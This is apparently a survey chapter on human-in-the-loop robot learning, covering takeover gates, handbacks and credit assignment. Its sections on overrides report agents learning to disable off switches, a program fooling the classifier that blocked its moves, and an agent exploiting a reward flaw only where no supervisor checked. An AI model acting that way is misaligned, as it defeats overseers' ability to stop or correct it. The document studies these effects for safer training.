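A threshold on disagreement can cause both missed and unnecessary requests for help. In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues found that the score did not trigger a request when the car ahead suddenly turned, although a human would have taken over. Later in training, it triggered a request on a curve that the policy could already handle.

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism learns a score that predicts when a human would take over. In states where the human has acted, the target is −1 for the human's action and +1 for any policy action that differs from it by more than a threshold. As the policy comes to match the human, fewer of its actions get a +1 and the score falls. A critic-style update also spreads high scores to earlier steps, so the score can rise before the policy makes a mistake. Without that update, the policy's success rate dropped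 from 82% to 57%.

With 2,000 steps of an expert's attention, the full method reached 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert reached 84%. In the human-gated methods, every step the expert watches counts towards the 2,000, so HG-DAgger stopped after 2,000 steps of driving, while the full method drove for 7,700. Counting watched steps is reasonable, but it probably explains much of the gap between HG-DAgger and the full method. ThriftyDAgger didn't have this disadvantage, since it drove for 9,500 steps.

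However, the expert was a neural network, and in the first two episodes it decided when to take over using the same difference between actions that the gate then learned. Real people seem to respond more to stalled progress, so their takeovers may be harder to predict.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan avoid imitating people's takeovers, because people get tired and can be too cautious near a hazard. Their gate, AGSA, estimates the long-term value of calling the person and of not calling, and picks the option with the higher value. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, steers for a few steps, and says whether this stretch went better than their previous one. The gate's reward combines the person's judgment of the call with a reward function that the system learns from the comparisons.

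Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who were new to the driving simulator and added random delays to the controls. The students were involved in 7,900 of 20,000 steps, compared with all 20,000 under the human-gated methods. Policies trained with AGSA succeeded on 40% of test routes, compared with 19% for RLIF. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration needed at 1.6 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF.

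A success rate of 40% is still low for driving. People rate the calls that AGSA's gate makes but not the moments when it should have called and didn't, so those moments affect the gate only indirectly, through the learned reward.

### One operator for several robots

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real robots that share a pool of operators. Its failure detector, FLOAT, turns the camera images into the policy's internal features. It then compares the episode so far with each demonstration using optimal transport, which finds the way of matching two sequences that gives the smallest total distance between them. The warning score is the distance to the closest demonstration. Because the score covers the whole episode so far, a single odd image has little effect on it.

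The threshold is a percentile of the scores from successful episodes, and the system adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms. When the score exceeds the threshold, the robot's request joins a queue, and an idle operator takes the oldest request. The robot can also rewind to the last step where its score was at most a fifth of the current value, while the operator restores the scene. In the peg episode, this could return the arm to a point before the tilt. The operator could then demonstrate how to keep the peg upright, which an ordinary takeover at step 12 does not show.

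FLOAT's accuracy across four tasks was nearly 95%, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful episodes it did not flag. It did less well in another comparison on hanging a mug, catching 78% of failures and raising a false alarm in about 18% of successful episodes. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually succeeded.

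Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius over three rounds. ARMADA needed more human control at first because of the rewinding, but its takeover rate then fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Running three robots in parallel produced more than twice as much correction data as running one for the same time. But a person still has to pick up objects such as a fallen mug, so the number of robots per operator depends partly on how often the robots need this kind of help.

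### Replacing the supervisor

These systems still need a person to respond when called. Saunders and colleagues automated that role in their Atari experiments. A person vetoed catastrophic moves for about four and a half hours, then a classifier trained on those decisions took over. It blocked all catastrophes in two games but only reduced their number in a third.

They estimate the human labour needed as

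human time = time per decision × steps per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For the game Pong, the estimated human time was 0.8 seconds per step × 166 steps per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Starting with a policy that had already learned to avoid catastrophes, and so had only one in about 100,000 steps, would have raised the estimate to 110 days. A careful policy makes its supervisor harder to train because it provides few examples of what to stop. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

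Newer systems also supply the corrective actions. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from an objective that charges for human takeovers:

maximise the expected sum of ( γᵗ · reward at step t − λ · yₜ )

Here yₜ is 1 if a human intervenes at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price. This expresses the aim of the system, while the rule for taking over is a fixed test for stalled progress. A network predicts what the camera features will look like after the policy's next action and estimates the value of that outcome. The system then looks at how the value V has changed over the last eight steps:

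Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − change in V, i steps ago)

The sum runs from i = 0 to 7. A recovery policy takes over once the predicted R reaches zero, which means recent progress has averaged less than 0.005 per step, with the latest steps counting most. If the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02 and the recovery policy takes over. If it has risen by 0.02 per step to reach 0.3, R is about −0.06 and the original policy continues.

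To give the recovery policy a target, the system searches a memory of earlier episodes for the most similar problem and retrieves a high-value state that the robot reached afterwards. It then executes eight steps towards that state and checks the score again. If the recovery policy cannot resolve the problem, a human can still take over.

On five real tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, this reduced the human takeover rate during training to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a method that combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers. Average success over 20 test episodes per task was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. When Deng and colleagues removed the trend-based trigger on two of the tasks, the takeover rate rose from 11.1% to 16.9%.

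UniIntervene learns when and how to recover before the main training starts, so what it learned can become outdated as the policy improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of controller part of the training. Its scheduler chooses between the learned policy and two helpers: a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that can move the arm and operate the gripper. The scheduler chooses again after the selected controller has acted for several steps. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for time and for each use of a helper. Handing back needs no separate rule, because it happens whenever the scheduler picks the learned policy.

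A scheduler like this could keep using reliable helpers and never detect that the policy had improved, much as UCRL2-MC can rely on outdated counts. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve stretches in which the policy must act without a helper. The policy passes a stretch if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The next stretches get longer after repeated passes and shorter after the policy leaves the path or has a safety failure.

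Human control fell to 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.8% for UniIntervene and 54.0% for HIL-SERL. Average success was 89.7%, the highest of the methods tested. On a ring-moving task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Other controllers had taken over much of the human's work, though. Across all five tasks, 56% of training steps used some kind of assistance. Success fell to zero on both of the tasks where the team removed the task-specific program. The 0.77% does not include the work of preparing that program, which may be considerable for a new task.

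The helper can also be another AI model. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a learned predictor scores how much a robot policy called π0.5 needs help. If at least four of the last five scores are above a threshold, or one is very high, control passes to Astra, a model that receives the camera images and π0.5's proposed action. Astra can correct the gripper's motion or return control.

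### Judging states the policy has not seen

The main objection to machine gates is that they are likely to fail at the same time as the policy. A policy is least reliable in states that its training data did not cover, and a critic trained on similar data is unreliable there too. Several copies of a policy may also agree on a wrong action. *Physical AI* points out that a gate's thresholds are only as useful as the estimates they are applied to.

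ThriftyDAgger's design is consistent with this objection, because an unfamiliar state triggers a call whatever the predicted risk, and the risk estimate only matters in familiar states. The results on the ring task suggest that this is sensible. With a human available, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, while the version that relied on risk alone succeeded in 12. Apparently, the risk estimate often failed to trigger a call when the policy needed help. The version that relied on novelty alone succeeded in 18 trials, but novelty has a weakness too. Xue and colleagues note that disagreement falls after a few visits to a dangerous region, even if the region is still just as dangerous.

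It may help to base the gate on something other than the policy's experience. FLOAT needs no examples of failure, because it measures how far an episode has moved away from the demonstrations. However, it can react late to a subtle early mistake, and on a new task it has no demonstrations to compare against. Reward-DAgger uses a general-purpose reward model, so the gate doesn't need retraining every time the policy changes. If the model's estimates are wrong, the gate calls the human at the wrong time, and a missed call can end in a crash. The harm to training is limited, though, because the policy still learns from human corrections.

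UniIntervene++ tests the policy instead of predicting how it will perform. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but it only works where a failed test is tolerable and somebody can step in.

The experiments show that gates can detect many failures on the tasks they were set up for. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how well gates would detect failures for a robot in a new building or a car in unfamiliar traffic, where the objection matters most. Deng and colleagues still want a human available for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

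### Handing back

Researchers have paid much less attention to when the human should hand back control. One likely reason is that in human-gated systems the person just lets go, so designers don't need a rule. A late call for help can also break something, while a late handback mostly takes up the person's time and may even improve the results, since a longer takeover provides more demonstrations to train on. Handbacks are also hard to evaluate, because if the person keeps control, nobody finds out whether the policy could have completed the task.

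The usual rule returns control when the policy's proposed action is close to the human's. In the peg episode, this would happen once the peg was upright and both the human and the policy would push it down. But a policy can match the human on one action and still be unable to finish the task, which is why ThriftyDAgger also checks the risk. The rule may also keep the human in control unnecessarily, for example when the human approaches an object from the left and the policy would approach it equally well from the right.

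*AutoIntervene* (2026) tests calls and handbacks separately. In the test, someone moved a box so that the robot's grasp failed. A handback counted as correct only after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to its lid. LazyDAgger missed failures. It also kept the operator in control too long because the human's and the policy's actions still differed during the recovery. With one threshold for both directions, a small rise in the score just after a handback could call the operator straight back. AutoIntervene sets a separate threshold for each direction. Before handing back, it also checks that the policy's proposed action resembles actions that succeeded in similar situations.

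AGSA hands control back after a fixed number of steps, normally four, though no single duration suits every task. Lengthening the takeover to ten steps cut the average score on one simulated walking robot from 94 to 31, and on another from 118 to 64. The simulated humans were often poor at the task, so longer takeovers gave them more time to make things worse. Shortening the takeover to two steps also lowered the first robot's score, to 78, but left the second's almost unchanged.

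*Body and Soul* (2026) sets more explicit conditions. Its supervisor, a model that interprets images and text, takes over from the robot's policy for a limited time. Before handing back, it places the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of anything the robot is carrying, and repeats the instruction for the current stage. It then lets the policy act briefly and checks whether the task is progressing. This check can catch a policy that agreed with its supervisor at handback but goes wrong again a few steps later.

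## Whether the policy learns to count on being rescued

If a person reliably fixes a robot's mistakes during training, risky moves succeed more often than they would without that help. A policy trained on the task reward may then favour those moves, and it will do badly once the person leaves. This depends partly on whether the training rule treats the person as part of the environment.

### A fast move and a careful one

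Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot arm can insert the peg with a fast move or a careful one. The fast move succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise jams the peg. A person watching can free a jammed peg seven times out of eight, which raises the fast move's success rate to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 95%. The careful move succeeds 90% of the time, with or without a person watching.

A policy that counts on being rescued picks the fast move, because that move succeeds 95% of the time with a person there to step in, compared with 90% for the alternative. When the person leaves, the policy still picks the fast move and succeeds only 60% of the time.

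This assumes that the policy cannot free a jammed peg itself, perhaps because that takes a harder push than its limits allow. If it can free the peg as well as the person can, the fast move succeeds 95% of the time without help and is the right choice. The fast move is better for a policy on its own only if the policy can free a jammed peg more than three times in four.

### Four definitions of the best policy

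Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one component, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the policy is π. Without takeovers, this is just the policy's own probability, π(a | s). With a gate that depends only on the state, it is

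P_A(a | π, s) = g(s) · π_h(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) · π(a | s)

where π_h is the human's policy. P_A can also depend on the policy as a whole, which covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. The same definition covers a damaged motor that sometimes does the wrong thing.

Several definitions of the best policy are equivalent in an ordinary decision process. Langlois and Everitt show that they can lead to different policies when the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose.

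The most direct definition of the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, overrides included. Evolution strategies search for it by trying many policies and favouring those that score well. They use only the final scores, so they adapt to overrides in any way that raises the score.

The other three definitions use a Q-function, and differ in which next action a′ they assume:

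Bellman optimality: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Virtual policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from the policy π

Empirical policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from P_A

In each case, the policy then picks the action with the highest Q. Two standard algorithms are Q-learning, which aims at Bellman optimality, and Sarsa, which uses the next action that actually occurs. With takeovers, Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the policy's own next action, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed.

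Overrides do not change the solution to the Bellman optimality equation. Q(s, a) describes what happens once the machine has executed a. An override changes how often the machine executes a, but not where a leads or what reward it brings. The rest of the equation assumes that the best action is taken next, regardless of who would actually be in control. P_A therefore does not appear in the equation, which is identical to the one for the same task without overrides.

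Virtual policy value ignores overrides for a similar reason. Empirical policy value accounts for later overrides but assumes the machine will execute the current action as chosen. It may also have no solution. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the supervisor replaces an action only if the policy always chooses it. The action looks best until the policy always chooses it, and then the override makes it look worse than an alternative.

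We apply these definitions to the peg without discounting and let the policy consider only pushes within its limits. The policy cannot free a jammed peg, so under Bellman optimality and virtual policy value the fast move has a value of 0.6, and the policy chooses the careful move. Under total reward and empirical policy value, the fast move has a value of 0.95, and the policy chooses it. If the policy can free the peg as well as the person does, it chooses the fast move under all four definitions.

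A learner that adapts to overrides seeks out the helpful ones, but it also avoids those that reduce its reward. Langlois and Everitt describe two ways a policy can do this. It can steer towards states with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its own actions or structure so as not to trigger one. They cite the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, in which a program learned to fool the classifier that was supposed to block its bad moves. Maximising total reward can lead to both kinds of avoidance, but maximising empirical policy value can lead only to the first.

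*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the adaptation to overrides to the training process. The policy does not see whether a person is about to override it, and it is frozen once training ends. A policy that makes the fast move because of past rescues will therefore keep making it after the person has left, unless someone retrains it.

### An earlier result on interruptions

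Langlois and Everitt build on a result from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which is concerned with overrides that reduce the reward a machine gets. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

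Orseau and Armstrong address the problem by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, much like a takeover. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as the best policy would if nobody ever interrupted again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement policy, as long as the probability of interruption rises gradually enough for the learner to keep exploring.

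They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, because Sarsa learns the value of the interrupted behaviour. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe place, or 1 per step on a route where interruptions can reduce the reward to 0. With a discount of 0.5, the safe place is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the safe place. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy, a variant that Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa.

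Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies can have this property. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that they do not by default, because maximising total reward means taking the interruptions into account.

### Whisky and gold

Ignoring overrides is not always good for a learner. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small grid where an agent earns 50 for reaching gold and loses 1 per step. A flask of whisky on the direct route is worth 5. But after drinking it, the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold, so it should walk around the flask.

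Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning method. The version with the Q-learning update drank the whisky, and the version with the Sarsa update avoided it. The Q-learning update assumes the agent can still walk straight to the gold after drinking.

In the off-switch task, an agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. The desired behaviour is to act as if it could not be stopped, and so to leave the button alone. Rainbow with the Q-learning update did this, while A2C, which learns from the rewards its own policy collects, pressed the button.

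They suggested that the difference was between off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt tested this on the off-switch task and a smaller whisky task:

| Method | Next action in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
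| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None (uses total reward) | Yes | No |

Every training run of a given method ended with the same behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so the behaviour depends on which next action the update uses. None of the four methods did the right thing on both tasks, because each either took overrides into account on both or ignored them on both.

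Researchers still use these tasks. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes both, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the off-switch task to language models.

### From small tables to real robots

Rigter and colleagues' critic uses the action the policy itself would take next, so by this analysis it should ignore takeovers. But the convergence proofs assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that learns from camera images over a few hundred episodes meets neither condition.

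Missing data is probably the more serious problem. If the person always rescues a jammed peg immediately, the data contain no examples of the policy dealing with a jam alone. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from the most similar examples, which here are the person's successful rescues. If the network estimates the policy's own chance of recovering from a jam at more than 75%, the learner will choose the fast move, even though its equation ignores takeovers.

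Random exploration may not solve this, because the person can override the exploratory actions too. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem requires some interruptions to fail so that the learner can see what would have happened without them. Letting an interruption fail is acceptable in a peg task but not when a car is heading for a wall. Help can also slow learning. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020), a Q-learning agent learned a puzzle more slowly when an expert played every second turn, apparently because the expert kept it from exploring.

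Whether a learner adapts to overrides can also depend on how many recorded steps of reward it adds up before using the critic's estimate. Rainbow normally adds up several. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one, because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The recorded steps reflect the executed actions, so the learner adapts to overrides even if the rest of its update ignores them. In the peg example, a rescue within those steps would directly raise the value of the fast move. This is one of several ways to give a policy too much credit for a mixed episode.

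The choice of which action to log can also determine whether the learner treats a takeover as part of the environment. Q-learning needs the executed action, and Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation to learn from that action instead of the proposed one. If the log contains only the proposed action, the override looks like a consequence of that action, and the learner takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can deliberately log only the proposed action to make Q-learning avoid the whisky, as long as the override depends only on the state and the proposed action.

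A policy can also learn to count on being rescued by accident. If a person frees the peg by hand, the log shows the robot's command followed by a free peg, so the command appears to have worked. This would happen under all four definitions.

A log with only executed actions avoids that error when the person steers the robot. But unless the log also marks who was in control, nobody can tell which successes needed help or whether the policy could have made the rescuing move itself. *Physical AI* therefore recommends recording proposed and executed actions separately. It also distinguishes steering the robot from moving the object by hand, and counts any success after a takeover as assisted, even if the policy finishes the task.

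Behaviour cloning does not estimate future reward, so a rescue cannot make the fast move look more valuable. A cloned policy may still need rescuing in every episode. In Spencer and colleagues' left-or-right example, this happens because the corrections never show how to avoid the problem.

### Taking the helper away

This kind of dependence is hard to detect with the usual tests. Cai and colleagues test their policies without the expert, which measures how well a policy does alone but not whether the rescues made it riskier. Yu and colleagues report a falling takeover rate, but their tests had an operator present. A policy that succeeds more often with help than without it does not necessarily depend on being rescued, because help improves almost any imperfect policy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the same intervention can count as a safety measure,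 as training data and as evidence of autonomy.

A better experiment trains one policy with help and another without, and then tests both in both conditions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with a shield, a program that blocks actions it predicts to be too dangerous. The learner was a deep Q-learning agent playing a two-player version of the game Snake. The table gives wins out of 1,000 games:

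| Training | Tested without the shield | Tested with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 870 | 913 |
| With the shield | 698 | 906 |
| With the shield and a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

Training with the shield led the agent to win 172 fewer times once the shield was removed. With the shield in place, the first two agents did almost equally well, so testing under training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

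In theory, the shield should not have affected what Q-learning learned. It probably did because the agent never tried the blocked actions and so never learned that they were dangerous. A penalty for blocked actions closed less than half of the gap.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, removed the shield during training instead. Their agents learned six small grid tasks while observing only part of the situation. The team kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. After training, the agents averaged 502 safety violations with the sudden switch-off and 5 with the gradual one, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had a shield.

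Carr and colleagues describe agents that lose the shield suddenly as "overly reliant" on it. But even those agents had about half as many violations as agents trained without it, whereas in Snake the shield made the final policy worse. One reason may be that the Snake policies were frozen once the shield was gone, while Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning. The shield also gave those agents more successes to learn from, because their tasks gave rewards so rarely that an unshielded agent seldom reached the goal.

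These results are only indirect evidence about human takeovers, because a shield prevents the mistake, while a person who takes over late lets the policy experience at least the start of it. Still, the results suggest withdrawing help gradually while training continues, where failures are tolerable. UniIntervene++ does part of this by including stretches without a helper.

### When to ignore takeovers

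If a human can take over only during training, the learner should usually ignore the takeovers, because the policy will later have to work without them. A machine that ignores takeovers is also easier to supervise, since it has nothing to gain from disabling an off switch or hiding a fault.

Langlois and Everitt show the second benefit in a small test. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

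Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa entered the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and were repeatedly caught. The empirical Sarsa agent moved to the simulation, where nobody stopped it from exploiting the flaw. Evolution strategies produced the policy that earned the most reward, which exploited the flaw in the real task but not in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that were repeatedly caught may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

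Ignoring overrides is harmful when they are permanent or when the machine can prevent damage to itself. A robot with a worn motor should plan around the fault, and a robot that could damage its motor should avoid doing so. A policy can also benefit from relying on a permanent safety system. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with a shield quickly learned to reach its goal while an adversary chased it, because it did not have to learn to avoid capture by trial and error.

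If a person will always be available, even the fast move may be reasonable. It fails 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the careful move, but it needs a takeover in 40% of episodes. If the careful move needs no takeovers, the fast move is better overall only when a takeover is less than an eighth as bad as a failure. The task reward doesn't count takeovers, so some methods also penalise them or, like *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), train the policy to keep them rare.

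## Crediting success when two controllers shared the episode

The reward in the peg episode arrives at step 20. By then the policy has tilted the peg, a person has straightened it, and the policy has pushed it in. A learner that trains on the task reward has to work out how much each action contributed to the success, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

The simplest approach credits each step with the return that followed it in the recording. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the tilt at step 8 gets 0.95¹², or about 0.54, even though the attempt succeeded only because the person stepped in.

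Suppose keeping the peg upright at step 8 would have avoided the four steps of straightening. The policy would then have finished at step 16, so keeping the peg upright is worth 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If the policy cannot straighten a tilted peg on its own, tilting it should be worth 0, which puts the two actions 0.66 apart. The rescue shrinks that gap to 0.12. A perfect critic would still rank the actions correctly, but a neural network trained on a few hundred episodes of camera images can easily be wrong by more than 0.12.

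### How a rescue gets into the critic

Many critics never use the recorded return. The one-step update described earlier relies on the critic's estimate for the policy's own next action. For step 11, this means the policy's action at step 12, which the person replaced. Suppose it would have been another push, which would have jammed the peg. The value of the tilt then depends on the critic's estimate for a push that never happened:

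| Critic's estimate for the push at step 12 | Resulting value of the tilt at step 8 |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct, because the peg jams) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.66 (the same as the human's straightening) | 0.54 |

This kind of critic passes credit back to the tilt only if it also overvalues the policy's action at the takeover. That error is likely, because a prompt takeover leaves no example in the data of what the push would have done. The policy is also trained to pick actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high by mistake. Normally the robot would try such an action and fail, which would correct the estimate, but the takeover prevents the failure.

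A high value for the tilt can also be correct, because the policy learns from the corrections and may eventually straighten the peg itself. Its own action at step 12 is then worth 0.66, and the tilt is worth 0.54. If the learner still valued the tilt at 0, the policy would needlessly avoid a state it can handle. The correct credit for step 8 therefore rises from 0 towards 0.54 during training. (If the learner treats the person as a permanent part of the environment, 0.54 is correct from the start.) A fixed label on the recorded step can't reflect this change, but a critic that follows the current policy can in principle keep up with it.

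### Training without a special rule

HIL-SERL, the baseline in the UniIntervene experiments, has no special rule for crediting mixed episodes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An operator first takes about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure, and a classifier learns from them to recognise success in camera images. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The critic uses the one-step update with the policy's own next action.

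The system stores its data in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects data during training. Human steps from takeovers go into both buffers, and the policy's steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 1,000 steps and the other holds 10,000, a human step from a takeover is sampled eleven times as often as a policy step. In the peg episode, this gives the four straightening steps much more influence than the tilt, but it doesn't change the tilt's target.

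The team advises operators against persistently making long, infrequent takeovers that end in success, because these cause the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make training unstable. One likely reason is that a person who always finishes the task leaves no record of how the policy would have done in the final stages. The policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. In the peg episode, the person follows this advice by handing back control after step 15.

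Elsewhere in the same paper, Luo and colleagues report using long, infrequent takeovers at first, when the policy was still poor, and shorter ones later. The two passages are compatible if long takeovers are a problem only when they continue beyond this early stage, but the paper doesn't give a maximum length or report an experiment comparing different lengths.

HIL-SERL's final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of twelve tasks and subtasks, such as inserting a memory module and fitting a timing belt. Imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate. For ten of the twelve, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and roughly as many takeovers. Most HIL-SERL policies took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but the timing belt policy took 6.

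Takeovers were essential for some tasks. The team ran a version with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers on three tasks. It inserted the memory module in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. Its success rate reached 100% only for flipping an object in a pan, where takeovers are impractical.

The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation. Luo and colleagues attribute this to discounting. Discounting also penalizes mistakes that the policy can repair, because repairs take time.

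A learner can succeed without correcting how it assigns credit. Human control fell to zero during training on the tasks where the team plotted it. This fits the idea that early overestimates matter less once the policy has learned to recover. But uncorrected credit may still slow learning, and some robots may not get enough training time to overcome it.

### Ending the episode at the takeover

A drastic remedy is to pretend that the episode ended when the person took over. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, did this with a real car that learned to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode, and then drove back to the centre of the lane for the next one. The learner ignored the driver's steering. Its critic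 used the target

reward + γ · (1 − d) · Q(next state, policy's next action)

where d is 1 at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, the target is just the reward, so nothing that happens after the takeover can raise the value of what came before.

The driver could also delete an episode after taking over for a reason unrelated to the policy's driving, such as another car needing the road. Otherwise, the takeover would have counted against the policy. Kendall and colleagues also warn that a car trained with this reward may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic.

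Their episodes never contained a handback. In *ReIL*, Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022) extend the idea to mixed episodes. They warn that if the critic overvalues actions that lead to a takeover, the policy could learn to "cheat" by making mistakes on purpose to get help.

Their critic cuts the connection at the last policy step before each takeover and keeps learning from the steps after it. In the peg episode, the cut comes at step 11, so the straightening and the final insertion still get credit for the success but the tilt gets none. The policy also learns to copy the human's actions.

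The reward at the cut needs some care. In a task where each step costs 1, ending the episode early would save the policy money, so to speak, and takeovers would become attractive. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore replace the reward at the cut with a constant r that satisfies

r < (lowest task reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the value of getting the lowest reward forever. With a reward of −1 per step and γ at 0.95, it is −20, so r has to be below −20. In the peg task the lowest reward is 0, so any negative r works.

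One bias remains because the target for a human step still uses the policy's own next action. If the policy would spoil the correction at the next step, the target undervalues the human's action.

The first test of ReIL was balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with a program as the supervisor. ReIL succeeded in all 20 runs and needed 271 supervised steps on average. A version that did not copy the supervisor, essentially Kendall and colleagues' method, succeeded in three of four runs and needed 979 steps. A third method, which applies a fixed penalty for each supervised step instead of cutting the episode, succeeded in 16 of 20 runs and needed 411 steps. HG-DAgger did as well as ReIL on this easy task, with 252 steps.

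On a real wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles, ReIL and HG-DAgger trained on the same recorded data. The ReIL policy then needed 0.27 supervised steps per episode, compared with 1.00 for the HG-DAgger policy, and steered much more smoothly. This comparison supports combining rewards with corrections, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cut.

Cutting the episode at the takeover discards all the information the rescue provides about the mistake. A tilt that a person fixes in four steps counts the same as a fault that takes a minute to repair, so training doesn't favor the smaller mistake. Training also can't credit the policy for learning to straighten a tilted peg unless the person starts leaving tilted pegs alone. Kendall and colleagues' version discards the human's actions as well, which the pole-balancing results suggest is a serious loss.

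### Lowering the value of suspect steps

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that keeps the episode whole and corrects only the steps that probably led to the takeover. PACT adds this correction to HIL-SERL.

PACT first finds the suspect steps, using a progress model trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate from the camera images and the arm's position how far along the task is. Each training label is the fraction of the demonstration completed, so a quarter of the way through, progress is 0.25. After an episode with a takeover, PACT searches back from the takeover to the nearest point where predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect stretch starts there and ends once predicted progress has risen for three steps in a row, or at the takeover if that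 never happens.

The size of the correction comes from the takeover itself. PACT assumes that the human's first action was better than the policy's, and checks whether the critic agrees:

A = the larger of 0 and Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, human's action)

Here s is the state at the takeover. For each step t in the suspect stretch, the new target is

ordinary target − A · exp(−3 · (end − t) ÷ (end − start))

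The exponential factor rises from about 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end. Liu and colleagues chose this shape because early actions may have been harmless exploration.

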